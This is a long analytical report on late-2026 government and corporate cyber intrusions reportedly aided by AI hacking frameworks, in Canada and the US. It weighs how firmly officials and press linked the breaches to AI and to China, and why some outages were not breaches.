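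The Canadian government also used the word "appears," stopping short of stating AI use as a fact. It presumably had some evidence, since it had weeks to study the activity and was willing to mention AI publicly. ThreatRoundup notes that neither statement explains the basis for the judgment. The term "AI-enabled tools" is broad and could mean an agentic offensive framework that ran most of the intrusion, or a more ordinary program that used a language model for one small job.

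Press reports varied in how firmly they linked the attack to AI. Digital Journal's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026), from the news agency AFP, reports Carney as saying that AI had aided the attack. The remarks quoted by the AP and Bloomberg don't go that far. In them, Carney confirmed that data had been compromised, then warned that AI would make this type of threat grow. The headline of The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) also treats the use of AI as settled, although the summary below it uses the more careful "appear to be using". The Brandon Sun's story, from The Canadian Press, says the activity "may be" the work of people using AI tools, which is slightly weaker than the government's statement.

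Neither Anand nor the Chief Information Officer named a tool in the statements of 30 November, but the Chief Information Officer cited a 21 November advisory from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that names Artex among other tools. The advisory was published four days before Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach, so it can't be a finding about NEXCOL. Its warning about Artex servers that target Canadian organizations doesn't mention government departments. It is reasonable to suspect Artex because it was so widespread, but no official statement in this case connects it to the stolen permit files.

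In a different incident, the telecommunications company Bell Canada confirmed on 17 November that an "agentic threat actor" had breached its internal systems, Xinhua reports. The breach exposed contact details, account numbers and service records of home and business customers. By calling the attacker "agentic", Bell described the intrusion as AI-assisted more directly than the government had described its own. Bell's breach shows that such attacks were reaching large Canadian organizations in the same month, which makes the government's suspicion about its own networks more plausible, but it is not evidence that the same people or tools were involved.

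### Outages as a form of defense

The Chief Information Officer warned that the government might take some public websites and services offline while it applied security patches. My Service Canada Account, where residents check their pensions and other benefits, was unavailable for four hours on Tuesday morning. Bloomberg reported that Canada had taken down a web service as it dealt with the breach. The outage does not indicate that intruders got into the service, and officials did not report a breach of pension or benefit records. Palliser Post describes NEXCOL as the only system that the government had confirmed as breached.

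Carney explained the outages to reporters as a cost of speed. Weaknesses in systems worldwide require a series of fixes, Carney said, and these can interrupt services because governments now have to act much faster than before. (Carney called this "some denial of service", a phrase that usually refers to an attack that floods a website with traffic. In context it seems to mean only that people temporarily couldn't use a service.)

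This policy is sensible. A department that needs three days to repair its systems can keep attackers out by disconnecting those systems until the repairs are done. People who need the service can't use it in the meantime. A four-hour outage on a benefits website is a nuisance, but a department that had to disconnect its systems every week would soon face a harder choice between safety and doing its job. The policy also works only for flaws that the department knows about.

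Carney's explanation suggests the government was worried about flaws in widely used software, not only a mistake specific to NEXCOL. The Chief Information Officer also mentioned patches in connection with "these attacks". Officials did not identify the software or say whether a patch had been available before the intrusion, so it is impossible to say whether faster updating would have protected the permit files.

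### Earlier warnings and the government's assurances

The Cyber Centre had been warning about AI-assisted attacks for months. After its June warning about fraudulent messages, it reported in September that attackers were using AI to find and attack internet-connected industrial control systems, which run physical equipment. The campaign affected energy, water, food and chemical facilities, among others. The October bulletin and the November advisory followed.

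Earlier, on 29 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) responded to reports of suspicious activity, including suspected AI agents, aimed at public government websites. It said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time" and noted that such sites routinely receive automated and malicious requests.

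The later breach doesn't show that this was wrong. The Chief Information Officer dated the unauthorized activity to the "past several weeks" before 30 November, which probably means October or November. The same attackers may have been testing government websites in September and succeeded later, or they may already have been inside without anyone noticing. Investigators would have to publish the date of the first unauthorized access to show which happened.

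The government's assurances are open to more criticism. In September the Cyber Centre described its security measures as "robust, layered" and its defense tools as "world-class", designed to detect and block malicious activity from any source. The Chief Information Officer repeated these sentences almost word for word in a statement on 30 November, although by then the government knew that intruders had reached NEXCOL. Anand also said that Global Affairs Canada "employs robust cyber security measures".

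In the government's defense, its own monitoring apparently uncovered the activity that led to the NEXCOL breach. No large organization can keep out every intruder, and it is better to detect a breach internally than to learn of it from a ransom note. But exporters who had just lost control of their files needed to know how long the intruders had access and what had failed, and the stock description of the defenses included neither.

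The government also had formal instructions for this kind of threat. The Chief Information Officer's statement links to a standing plan for managing cyber incidents and to a directive on "readiness in the frontier artificial intelligence era". Carney said that Canada had identified the danger in its national security strategy about four weeks earlier. So Ottawa can't easily claim surprise. Parliament or an auditor could fairly ask whether NEXCOL met the directive's requirements before the breach. The answer would show whether the instructions were inadequate or the department had not yet carried them out.

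### The appeal to other governments

On 1 December, Carney responded to the breach partly by calling for international cooperation against AI-assisted attacks, and he promised to say more later that week about the work of Canadian agencies. He also welcomed Britain's plan to make AI safeguards a priority when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. An agreement there could eventually affect how companies release powerful models, but it would do little to help a department that has to repair a website immediately, and it could not take away the tools that attackers already have.

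When Nextgov published its story on 2 December, Anand was planning to discuss collective responses to cyber and hybrid threats at an upcoming meeting of NATO foreign ministers. (Hybrid threats combine means such as hacking, sabotage and disinformation, usually without open war.) This plan connects the Canadian breach to NATO more directly than anything in the coverage of the alliance's tenfold rise in spending, although it shows only that Canada intended to raise the subject with its allies.

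Other governments had made similar disclosures. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that AI tools had enabled an attack on the UK's welfare and pensions department that forced some services offline the week before. Earlier in November, the European Commission had said it was dealing with an AI-assisted attack it first detected on 22 October. It had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. The Canadian government mentioned "similar incidents" around the world but did not link its own case to either attack, according to the AP.

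## The CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department breaches

Three intrusions into U.S. government systems became public between 16 and 24 November. They affected an intelligence system that the CIA shares with other agencies, the FBI's national crime database, and the applications that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses to pay farmers. Canadian ministers announced the NEXCOL theft themselves, but Americans learned of these intrusions mainly from reporters with unnamed sources.

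On 24 November, a New York Times story tied Artex to the intelligence system breach and mentioned the FBI and USDA incidents without connecting them to AI. On 4 December, the newspaper reported that officials now associated Artex with all three, though they were less certain about the FBI and USDA than about the CIA (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

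### The spy agencies' open-source intelligence system

Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can look up or buy, such as news, social media posts, satellite images and commercial databases. The term is unrelated to open-source software such as Artex. The system the hackers entered searches this material for patterns and facts useful to analysts. The CIA shares the system with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies maps and imagery.

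The New York Times story of 24 November, which also ran in The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), says only that the discovery was made "recently". The story's sources did not say when the hackers had entered.

They said the breach had exposed some unclassified information but could not specify what. Two of them believed the exposed data included information from other government agencies, according to YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026). If so, the breach affected more agencies than the three that used the system. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) refers to at least two other spy agencies "reportedly hit the same day". These are probably ODNI and the NGA, affected through the same system rather than by separate break-ins.

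A source told the news site CyberScoop that the intrusion had caused a disruption but the exposure was limited. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes the source as saying the hack did not involve "our classified networks". The word "our" suggests someone inside one of the agencies, who would be well informed but also have a reason to play down the breach. The source also said that no other systems were "currently" at risk.

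Every source who described the intelligence system called it unclassified, but some coverage makes the target sound more secret. A Reuters story on AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), refers to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI". Infobae's Spanish version of the New York Times story, *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), refers to "redes confidenciales", which an American reader could take for "Confidential", a U.S. classification level.

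Officials have confirmed less than some coverage suggests. The CIA declined to comment, and the NGA did not respond. An ODNI official, whom the newspaper did not name, said there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026) counts ODNI as having confirmed the intrusion. That is a fair reading, since an office would be unlikely to describe the effects of a breach that never happened, but the remark does not cover what the hackers took or how they got in. The summary attached to CyberScoop's story says that both the CIA and ODNI confirmed the breach, but according to the story itself, the CIA declined to comment and ODNI had not yet responded.

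There is little reason to doubt that the breach occurred. Sources confirmed it to The New York Times, CyberScoop, the Associated Press and Nextgov, though some outlets may have relied on the same source. DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cites one source who confirmed the breach and a second who said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. CyberScoop was told something similar.

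The evidence of AI use is weaker. In November, some of the New York Times' sources said they believed the hackers had used Artex. According to ThreatRoundup, Nextgov reported this too, though it may have been repeating the Times. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that by December officials were "quite confident" of the hackers' ties to China, but it does not apply those words to the use of Artex. ThreatRoundup also notes that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the use of Artex, and that nobody had published how the hackers got in, what flaw they exploited or any traces of the attack. Outside experts therefore had no technical evidence with which to check the claim.

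### Why unclassified data can be revealing

A record of how analysts use an open-source system can be secret even though the underlying data is public. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told CyberScoop that the value for an adversary is in seeing what the CIA and ODNI do with the data. If analysts spent three weeks looking up one shipping company, two ports and a retired general, anyone reading their searches could guess what they suspected, and the shipping company's owners could change their routes before Washington acted. Similarly, if nobody had searched for a factory in a year, its operators would have some reason to think that they had escaped notice.

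Purchased data raises a different concern, because harmless-looking sets can identify people when someone combines them. Take a city with a million phone users and a commercial file showing roughly where each phone spends its nights and its working days. If one user in 2,000 sleeps on a particular block and one in 1,000 works in a particular building, and the two are unrelated, the expected number who do both by chance is

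$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.5.$$

Two facts that each match hundreds of people often match only one person when combined. If a location file places someone at a government office and on the block where an employee lives, it shows that employee's daily movements. Data brokers sell such files to many customers, so a foreign intelligence service might get one without hacking anybody. Stealing the U.S. agencies' copies would also show which files the agencies considered worth buying.

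Analysts base their judgments on open-source data as well as secret reporting. Intruders who can change the open-source data might also mislead analysts with a few false entries, without touching any classified system. No source has reported tampering in this case.

Systems of this kind are also hard to protect because, as Bernstein noted, analysts need a public internet connection to use them, which gives attackers a way to reach them. The CIA has not said what this one held, so it is unclear whether the hackers could see search records or purchased files. The breach could have exposed anything from news articles to information that reveals American intelligence priorities.

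### The FBI's National Crime Information Center

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is the database that American police consult when they stop a car or detain someone. YAC News, citing the FBI's notice, reports that the bureau set it up in 1967 and that it connects police and justice agencies in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the U.S. territories. Officers use it to look up warrants, missing people, protection orders and criminal histories. MPR News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), from the Associated Press, also lists stolen property.

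CNN reported on Friday 20 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of NCIC, citing people briefed on the matter. The Associated Press then found its own source, as the headline of ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) indicates. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) reports that sources told both outlets the attack took place on Thursday 19 November. Only this case, of the three, has a reported date for the attack itself, although the sources may have meant the day the FBI noticed it.

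The FBI's earlier breach involved its job site, not NCIC. Greig reports that a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the site in September and allegedly stole information on every FBI employee. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI's National Crime Information database hacked for second time* instead implies that hackers had broken into NCIC before.

No one has publicly established what the NCIC hackers saw or took. Sabin (2026) wrote in *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* that the breach could affect local police and anyone who has been arrested or reported missing. These are the people with records in the database, a much larger group than those whose records the hackers reached.

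The damage depends heavily on how the intruders got in. A program using one police officer's login could make 86,400 requests a day at one per second, but that many from one account ought to attract attention. An intruder with privileged access might copy large parts of the database at once, or change it.

Even a few lookups could do harm. A fugitive could learn of a warrant in time to flee, a foreign intelligence service could check whether American police were looking for one of its agents, and a violent person might use a protection order to find someone hiding from them. Altered records would be worse, because an officer who sees a false warrant may arrest an innocent person. These risks are inferred from the contents of the database, and there are no reports that any of this happened.

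President Trump appeared to confirm the breach in a telephone interview with Fox News on 21 November, saying "it's not good" and "I don't like that". The headline of Miller (2026), *FBI's NCIC criminal database hacked, Trump confirms*, is more definite than the New York Times, which wrote that he "appeared to confirm" it. The difference is small, because Trump was answering a question about the FBI hack, said he had been briefed and did not dispute that it had occurred.

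Trump's comments are a less useful guide to what the hackers accessed. According to Greig, the president said the breach might let the public see investigative files about him. Published descriptions of NCIC mainly list short records that police need quickly, such as warrants and stolen cars, rather than full case files. Greig writes that agencies also use it to share information on investigations, so Trump's suggestion isn't impossible, but nothing else in the coverage supports it.

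Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a firmer confirmation the next day, telling ABC that he had talked to the FBI and that "they have an incident". The FBI had made no public statement about NCIC by 4 December, according to YAC News. FBI director Kash Patel declined to discuss the hack, citing an ongoing investigation, according to the headline of another story by Starks.

The claim that AI was involved dates from 4 December. It comes from unnamed officials and cybersecurity experts, who told the New York Times that China-linked hackers using Artex had likely compromised the database. Some of the experts may have lacked access to the FBI's evidence and inferred this from the pattern of other attacks.

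A day later, the FBI's notice on agentic offensive frameworks added law enforcement to the sectors under attack. The timing makes a connection to NCIC plausible, but "law enforcement" also includes county sheriffs' offices, and the notice "names no victims and gives no incident count", as Reyes (2026) points out in *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government*.

### The Agriculture Department's farm payment applications

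The incident affected applications that USDA staff use to pay farmers under many federal programs and to track the department's farm loans and aid. Farmers can also use some of these applications to check the status of their loans and aid.

The department's security center "uncovered a security incident", according to an internal email that DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported on 19 November in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*. Chris Rottler, a technology official at the USDA center that handles farm programs, sent the email on Monday 16 November, according to a Daily Mail story that doc maverick (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic as *Cybersecurity breach at USDA triggers widespread shutdowns*. The shutdowns had begun by that Monday, so the public found out at least three days after the staff did.

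The best-documented harm from the Agriculture Department breach is the interruption of service. Loan, payment and aid tools were down for days, and the department reset every database password, according to Henderson's *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say* (2026). Henderson cites NBC News, which spoke to two former USDA officials. A source in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) gave a similar account of the payment tool. The outage came shortly before an enrollment deadline, which Henderson's article describes as "weeks" away in one place and "days" away in another.

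DiMolfetta and Heckman say that IT staff took the systems offline, so the outage was at least partly USDA's own defense, like Ottawa's shutdown of NEXCOL. The department also reset every database password, which suggests that it feared the intruders had obtained some of them or could not tell which ones were safe. The reset doesn't show that anyone copied the databases. Nextgov initially reported that it was unclear whether data had left the department, and none of the later accounts settles the question. Farmers would have good reason to want an answer, because a payment system has to hold bank details.

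A delay of a few days in loans and payments can hurt a farmer with a feed bill due, but it does not stop a harvest or close a slaughterhouse. The Daily Mail headline, which raised fears for America's food supply, therefore seems exaggerated.

USDA is the only one of the agencies to have publicly confirmed its own case. On 20 November it confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline, YAC News reports. "Cyber threat" could mean a break-in or a danger that staff caught in time. USDA has therefore confirmed the outage and its general cause, but the claim that hackers got inside depends more on the former officials and on those who spoke to the New York Times.

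The evidence that AI was used is the same as for NCIC. Some officials and experts told the newspaper that hackers using Artex had likely attacked the department. USDA did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The public details, such as the password reset and the shutdown, would also be consistent with an intrusion that did not involve AI.

### Whether the attacks came in quick succession

Officials told the New York Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. They said that so many successes at once were unusual and suggested that AI was making it easier for Chinese hackers to break in. Their argument relies on timing, and the public dates support it only weakly.

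The three breaches came to light over eight days, from 16 to 24 November, as YAC News' article explains. Its summary of 24 November instead says that hackers reached the systems "within eight days". The hackers could have entered USDA's systems in October, and no one has given even an approximate date for the break-in at the intelligence system.

The breaches may have begun at different times even though they were discovered close together. On 13 November, the FBI published an alert about Artex with technical signs for defenders to look for. If several agencies searched their logs for those signs, they could have found intrusions from different months in the same week. Reporters were also paying close attention after the run of technology outages that month, so incidents that might once have stayed internal became news. The NCIC attack is the best evidence against this explanation, if it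 did begin on 19 November.

Joe Lin, chief executive of the cyber company Twenty, said that attackers who use tools like Artex gain speed but are "trading off on stealth" and depth, Constantin reports. If Lin is right, AI-assisted intrusions should often be shallow and quickly discovered. The limited exposure described by CyberScoop's source is consistent with that, but many break-ins without AI are also limited. The New York Times reported that it was unclear how far the three intrusions reached and whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier Chinese campaigns.

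The dates of entry would help show whether the three break-ins were a single automated campaign. If they happened within a few days of each other and used the same server or the same sequence of steps, that would be good evidence of one. If they were months apart, human hackers could have done the work at their usual pace.

### What CISA confirmed, and the status of each case

CISA's public alert mentions "numerous" incidents at federal civilian agencies, which makes the officials' account of these three cases more believable. But the alert names none of the three victims, so it can't be cited as confirmation of any one case.

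The USDA and FBI breaches could both be among CISA's incidents, because USDA is a civilian department and the FBI is part of another, the Department of Justice. The breach of the intelligence system is less likely to be one of them, because CISA's authority does not cover certain systems that intelligence agencies run. CISA declined to comment to Reuters on the New York Times report, and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne.

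Press reports sometimes mention the alert and the victims together. Greig, for instance, follows an account of the alert with a list of agencies that had "disclosed breaches in recent weeks", including the CIA and the FBI. The list is background to the alert and did not come from CISA. "Disclosed" is too strong for these two agencies, since one declined to comment and the other had said nothing publicly.

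No agency has publicly tied any of the three intrusions to AI, and the table therefore has unnamed sources throughout its last column.

| System | Official confirmation | Known harm | Source of the AI link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence system (CIA, ODNI, NGA) | Partial. An unnamed ODNI official described its effects; the CIA declined to comment and the NGA did not respond | Exposure of some unclassified information; a disruption of unstated length | Unnamed officials and others familiar with the case, from 24 November |
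| National Crime Information Center (FBI) | Indirect. Trump appeared to confirm a hack and Clayton confirmed "an incident"; the FBI made no public statement | None established | Unnamed officials, along with cybersecurity experts, on 4 December ("likely") |
| Farm payment applications (USDA) | Yes, for a cyber threat that forced the applications offline; no confirmation of stolen data | Loan, payment and aid tools offline for days | Unnamed officials, along with cybersecurity experts, on 4 December ("likely") |

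## Other U.S. breaches, and outages that were not breaches

CISA made the broadest official statement about AI-assisted intrusions in the United States in its alert of 1 December, which said that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents". The victims were federal civilian agencies; state, local, tribal and territorial governments; and critical infrastructure organizations, which include power companies, hospitals, banks and many other private businesses. CISA made the statement under its own name, unlike the sources who linked AI to the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department breaches.

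The alert refers to "numerous" incidents, which could mean 15 or 500, and does not identify the victims or the damage. CISA doesn't say how many incidents involved each of the three groups, so most of the victims may have been town governments and water utilities. U.S. law defines "incident" broadly enough to include an imminent threat to a system, so some of these cases may be attacks that defenders stopped before anyone got in.

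CISA has good reasons to keep the names secret. Victims are more willing to ask for help if their names stay confidential, and attackers would learn from a public list which of their intrusions defenders had found. A count without names seems less sensitive, although if only a few federal agencies were affected, reporters might match them to breaches already in the news. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the frameworks are used in 2% of the incidents CISA handles or 40%, or whether that share is rising.

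CISA's alert refers to the "Federal Civilian Executive Branch", which excludes the Defense Department, Congress and the courts. The federal incidents in the alert therefore can't include the breach of the Pentagon's personnel records or the attack on the bankruptcy courts' notice system.

### Federal breaches with no public link to AI

Some of the breaches Greig listed alongside the alert are older than "recent weeks". The firearms bureau's breach became public in August and the Pentagon's in September.

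The Pentagon breach is the largest. According to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026), it exposed Social Security numbers and job details from the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the military's personnel records. It affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead ones, so both "nearly" and "more than" 3 million appear in headlines. A defense official said a small number of unauthorized users had access from October 2025 to July 2026. No public evidence ties this breach to AI. Nearly all of that access came before the public release of Artex, and nine months of unnoticed access doesn't resemble the high-volume bursts that CISA tells defenders to watch for.

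The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On 24 November it announced "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and took some of them offline. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reports that investigators had no evidence of a breach of the database of bank reports or the database of companies' true owners, though this early finding could change. Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*, reports that the bureau had not said what was exposed and had given filers until 30 December. Nothing published connects the intrusion to AI. Greig's story mentions Artex only in describing the CIA breach reported the same day.

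DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack on Senture disrupts federal trucking registration phone support* (2026) reports that an attack hit Senture, a contractor that runs the telephone help center for Motus, the Transportation Department's online registration system for truckers. Truckers lost phone support but could still use online tickets and chat. Despite some of the coverage, there is no sign that anyone broke into Motus itself, and the department said that the trucking agency's data was not compromised. The public account contains no evidence that AI was used.

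Hackers breached a computer system holding information about the targets of investigations by ATF, the Justice Department's firearms bureau. Greig (2026), in *DOJ firearms agency says hackers breached system containing investigation targets*, reports that the system was not connected to any other at the bureau, but that ATF still called the breach a "major incident". Qilin, a criminal group that specializes in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), added ATF to the website where it names its victims. It posted no samples of stolen data, and its role is unconfirmed. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Qilin's involvement would not suggest that they needed it, since the group was already one of the most active ransomware groups in 2025.

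On 9 October, the center that produces and sends bankruptcy court notices, run by the contractor BAE Systems, stopped working. DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident halts U.S. bankruptcy court notices nationwide* (2026) reports that the judiciary identified neither an attack method nor a culprit. Again, no public evidence suggests that AI was involved. BAE later said that "no data was extracted", according to Greig (2026), in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*. Because of the delays, court officials declared a 90-day emergency, which let judges extend deadlines for people who had not received their notices.

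On 28 October, hackers released data on 41,000 Department of Homeland Security employees. The department said it was aware of the breach and working to address it. Greig reports no use of AI in that case either.

Hackers were using suppliers to reach or disrupt larger organizations long before Artex existed, so the two attacks on contractors don't by themselves point to it, even though the FBI says Artex is especially good at finding neglected systems at the edge of a network. Federal breaches were also common before 2026. Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaking into the Treasury in both 2024 and 2025. A cluster of breaches in the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the tools used in any one of them. Agencies often keep an attacker's methods secret, so AI may have played a part in some of these cases, but the published facts give no reason to suspect it in one case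 more than another.

### The aerospace case

Google found that intruders in the U.S. aerospace sector had used Cairn, the framework that Amazon saw in the attacks on Asian universities. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the finding on 16 November in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*. Greig writes that Google considered Cairn adept at getting from a target's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, to the attacker's objective.

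The evidence of AI use is better here than for any of the federal breaches above, because a named company with its own investigators identified the tool. There is less information about the harm, as the coverage names no victims and doesn't describe any stolen designs or records. The number of intrusions is also uncertain, since DiMolfetta's headline refers to one intrusion and Greig to "intrusions of companies".

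Aerospace companies hold plans for aircraft, satellites and weapons that would interest a foreign intelligence service. Many of these companies also count as critical infrastructure under the U.S. government's definition, which includes defense contractors and some manufacturers. Google's case could therefore be one of CISA's "numerous" incidents, and a tally of known AI-assisted intrusions that includes both might count it twice.

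### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency suffered technical failures. A network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a coordinated attack, but *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that cybercriminals or other bad actors had caused them.

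Some coverage made it harder to tell outages from breaches. On 19 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues opened their Associated Press story with dead email inboxes, banking delays and grounded planes. The 25 November update added the breach of the CIA's unclassified system to the same list, though the other incidents appeared to come from updates, security patches or other malfunctions rather than intrusions.

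The official explanation is probably right. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade, and the five organizations run very different systems. The NSA's case calls for the most caution, because outsiders can't inspect its network and a spy agency would have reasons to hide a successful attack. Still, no evidence of one has emerged, and The Record reported on 20 November that the agency had resumed normal operations.

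AI may have contributed indirectly, through hurried patching, which Carney gave as the reason for Canada's outages. Researchers now use AI to find software flaws, so organizations have more patches to install. Patches sometimes break working software. Careful IT departments normally test each patch on a few spare machines first, but they may no longer think they have time. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to hurried patching.

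Suppose an organization installs 40 patches a month and one in 200 causes an outage. It can expect an outage about every five months. If the number of patches triples to 120, and shorter testing doubles the risk to one in 100, it can expect 1.2 outages a month. That is six times as many, without any attacker touching the network. (The numbers are invented, but the two effects do multiply.)

Of the five organizations' outages, only the NSA's has an official explanation of this kind. Microsoft's server upgrade may have been ordinary maintenance, and the company said AI did not cause its outage. Nobody has shown that hurried patching grounded the flights.

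Governments in Europe deliberately took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An outside observer would have seen much the same thing, a page that didn't load, whether the cause was an attack, a failed patch or a precaution. An outage alone is therefore poor evidence of an intrusion, let alone an AI-assisted one.

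### The estimate of 30% to 100% more breaches

The best-known figure for the overall rise comes from a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at between 30% and 100%, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the Reuters story. Some firms compared October with the same period of 2025, and others with the rest of 2026.

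Later reports lost some of this detail. Greig's summary on 1 December gives the range as a comparison with last year and dates the rise to "the last month", which a reader would take to mean November. Kobie (2026) says at the start of *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that breaches have doubled since last year, and gives the full range only in the next paragraph.

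The firms also counted different things:

| Firm | What it counted | Change reported for October |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many (comparison period not given) |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
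| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by around two-thirds on October 2025 or another period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

Seven firms gave a plain comparison with the year before: Sygnia, Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7, Booz Allen Hamilton, Sophos and Huntress. The median is Rapid7's 41% increase, and only three of the seven fall within the 30% to 100% range. A fair summary would be "roughly 40% more, with wide variation," but seven firms are too few to represent the industry, let alone every organization that hackers attacked.

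Requests for help are an especially weak measure of breaches. The shortage of available firms inflates the numbers, because a company with one breach may call five firms before finding one that can take the work. News of attacks can also lead worried companies to request investigations that find nothing. The Google-owned security company Wiz reported three times as many requests to investigate *suspected* breaches, and some of those suspicions were presumably wrong.

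The firms were under strain, however. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. One company it rejected that day tried to pay a ransom, and Segal said the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

How much of the rise is due to AI is a separate question, which the survey did not measure. Suppose AI caused all of it. If incidents rose by a fraction $r$ over the year before, the share of this year's incidents that are additional is

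$$\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

The share is 23% for a 30% rise and 50% for a doubling. Even on this generous assumption, the previous year's level would account for between half and three-quarters of October's incidents. Hackers may have used AI in some of those too, so the formula gives the size of the increase, not the share of attacks involving AI. Someone who hears only that a breach occurred in October therefore has little reason to assume that AI made it possible.

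The firms' interpretations differ. Terrell Cox, a Microsoft vice president, saw increases "across the board". Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7's count had been climbing for a year, so some of the growth began before Artex, and its number of severe incidents stayed level while minor ones rose sharply, Claims Journal reports. That pattern would fit automated tools attempting many more intrusions but getting deep into few systems, though better detection of minor intrusions could also produce it.

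Sophos's incident count was flat, but its billable hours rose 23%, so the average case apparently took more work. All these firms sell protection or help after an attack, which gives them a commercial interest in alarming figures and makes the flat results from Sophos and Huntress more persuasive. October was an unusual month, with the PHP emergency and the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so a single comparison with the previous October can't establish a trend.

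## How to judge whether AI was used and who was behind it

A headline such as "China-linked hackers used AI to breach the FBI" makes three claims: that someone got into a system, that AI did part of the work, and that people tied to a particular country directed it. An investigator may be certain that someone broke in but have little idea who it was or what software they used.

### Whether anyone got in

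Large agencies receive hostile traffic all the time, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that being a target of state-sponsored hackers is "close to routine" for a federal agency. A successful sign-in by someone with no right to the account, or a new account that no employee created, would be good evidence of an intrusion. Finding the agency's files on a machine the attackers control would also prove a data breach.

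A lack of such records does not rule out an intrusion, since the intruder may have deleted them, and a sign-in with a stolen password can look like normal activity. Public statements can also be unclear, because words such as "hit", "reached" and "affected" can describe anything from a failed attempt to a theft. The first versions of two U.S. government documents from 2026 did not clearly distinguish between the two.

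The Justice Department announced on 26 August that it had seized internet domains in a case against QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Its press release called a long list of organizations the group's victims. Two days later the department changed "victims" to "targets", explaining that the release had gone beyond the FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the seizures. Vicens and Satter (2026), in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*, compare the announcement with the affidavit and with an advisory that the FBI and two military cyber agencies issued on the same day. The findings differ widely among organizations that the first release treated alike:

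| Organization | What investigators reported |
|---|---|
| Senate | An unsuccessful attempt in March 2026 |
| NASA | An unsuccessful attempt, because NASA had patched the software |
| Federal Reserve | Targeted; not among the named victims |
| Justice Department | Targeted; not among the named victims |
| Energy Department | Intrusions at three national laboratories in September 2024 |
| Health and Human Services | Intrusions at the National Institutes of Health and another agency in September 2024 |

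News coverage often says that hackers targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but did not breach them. The evidence is stronger for the Senate, where investigators reported a failed attempt. The claim about the Federal Reserve is inferred from its absence from the list of victims. The department said only that the hackers had targeted all the agencies and that "only some were compromised".

The first press release exaggerated the campaign, but someone who read only the correction might underestimate it just as badly. The hackers did get into the laboratories and the health agencies. According to the advisory, they also stole data from unnamed defense contractors, financial institutions and universities in May 2024.

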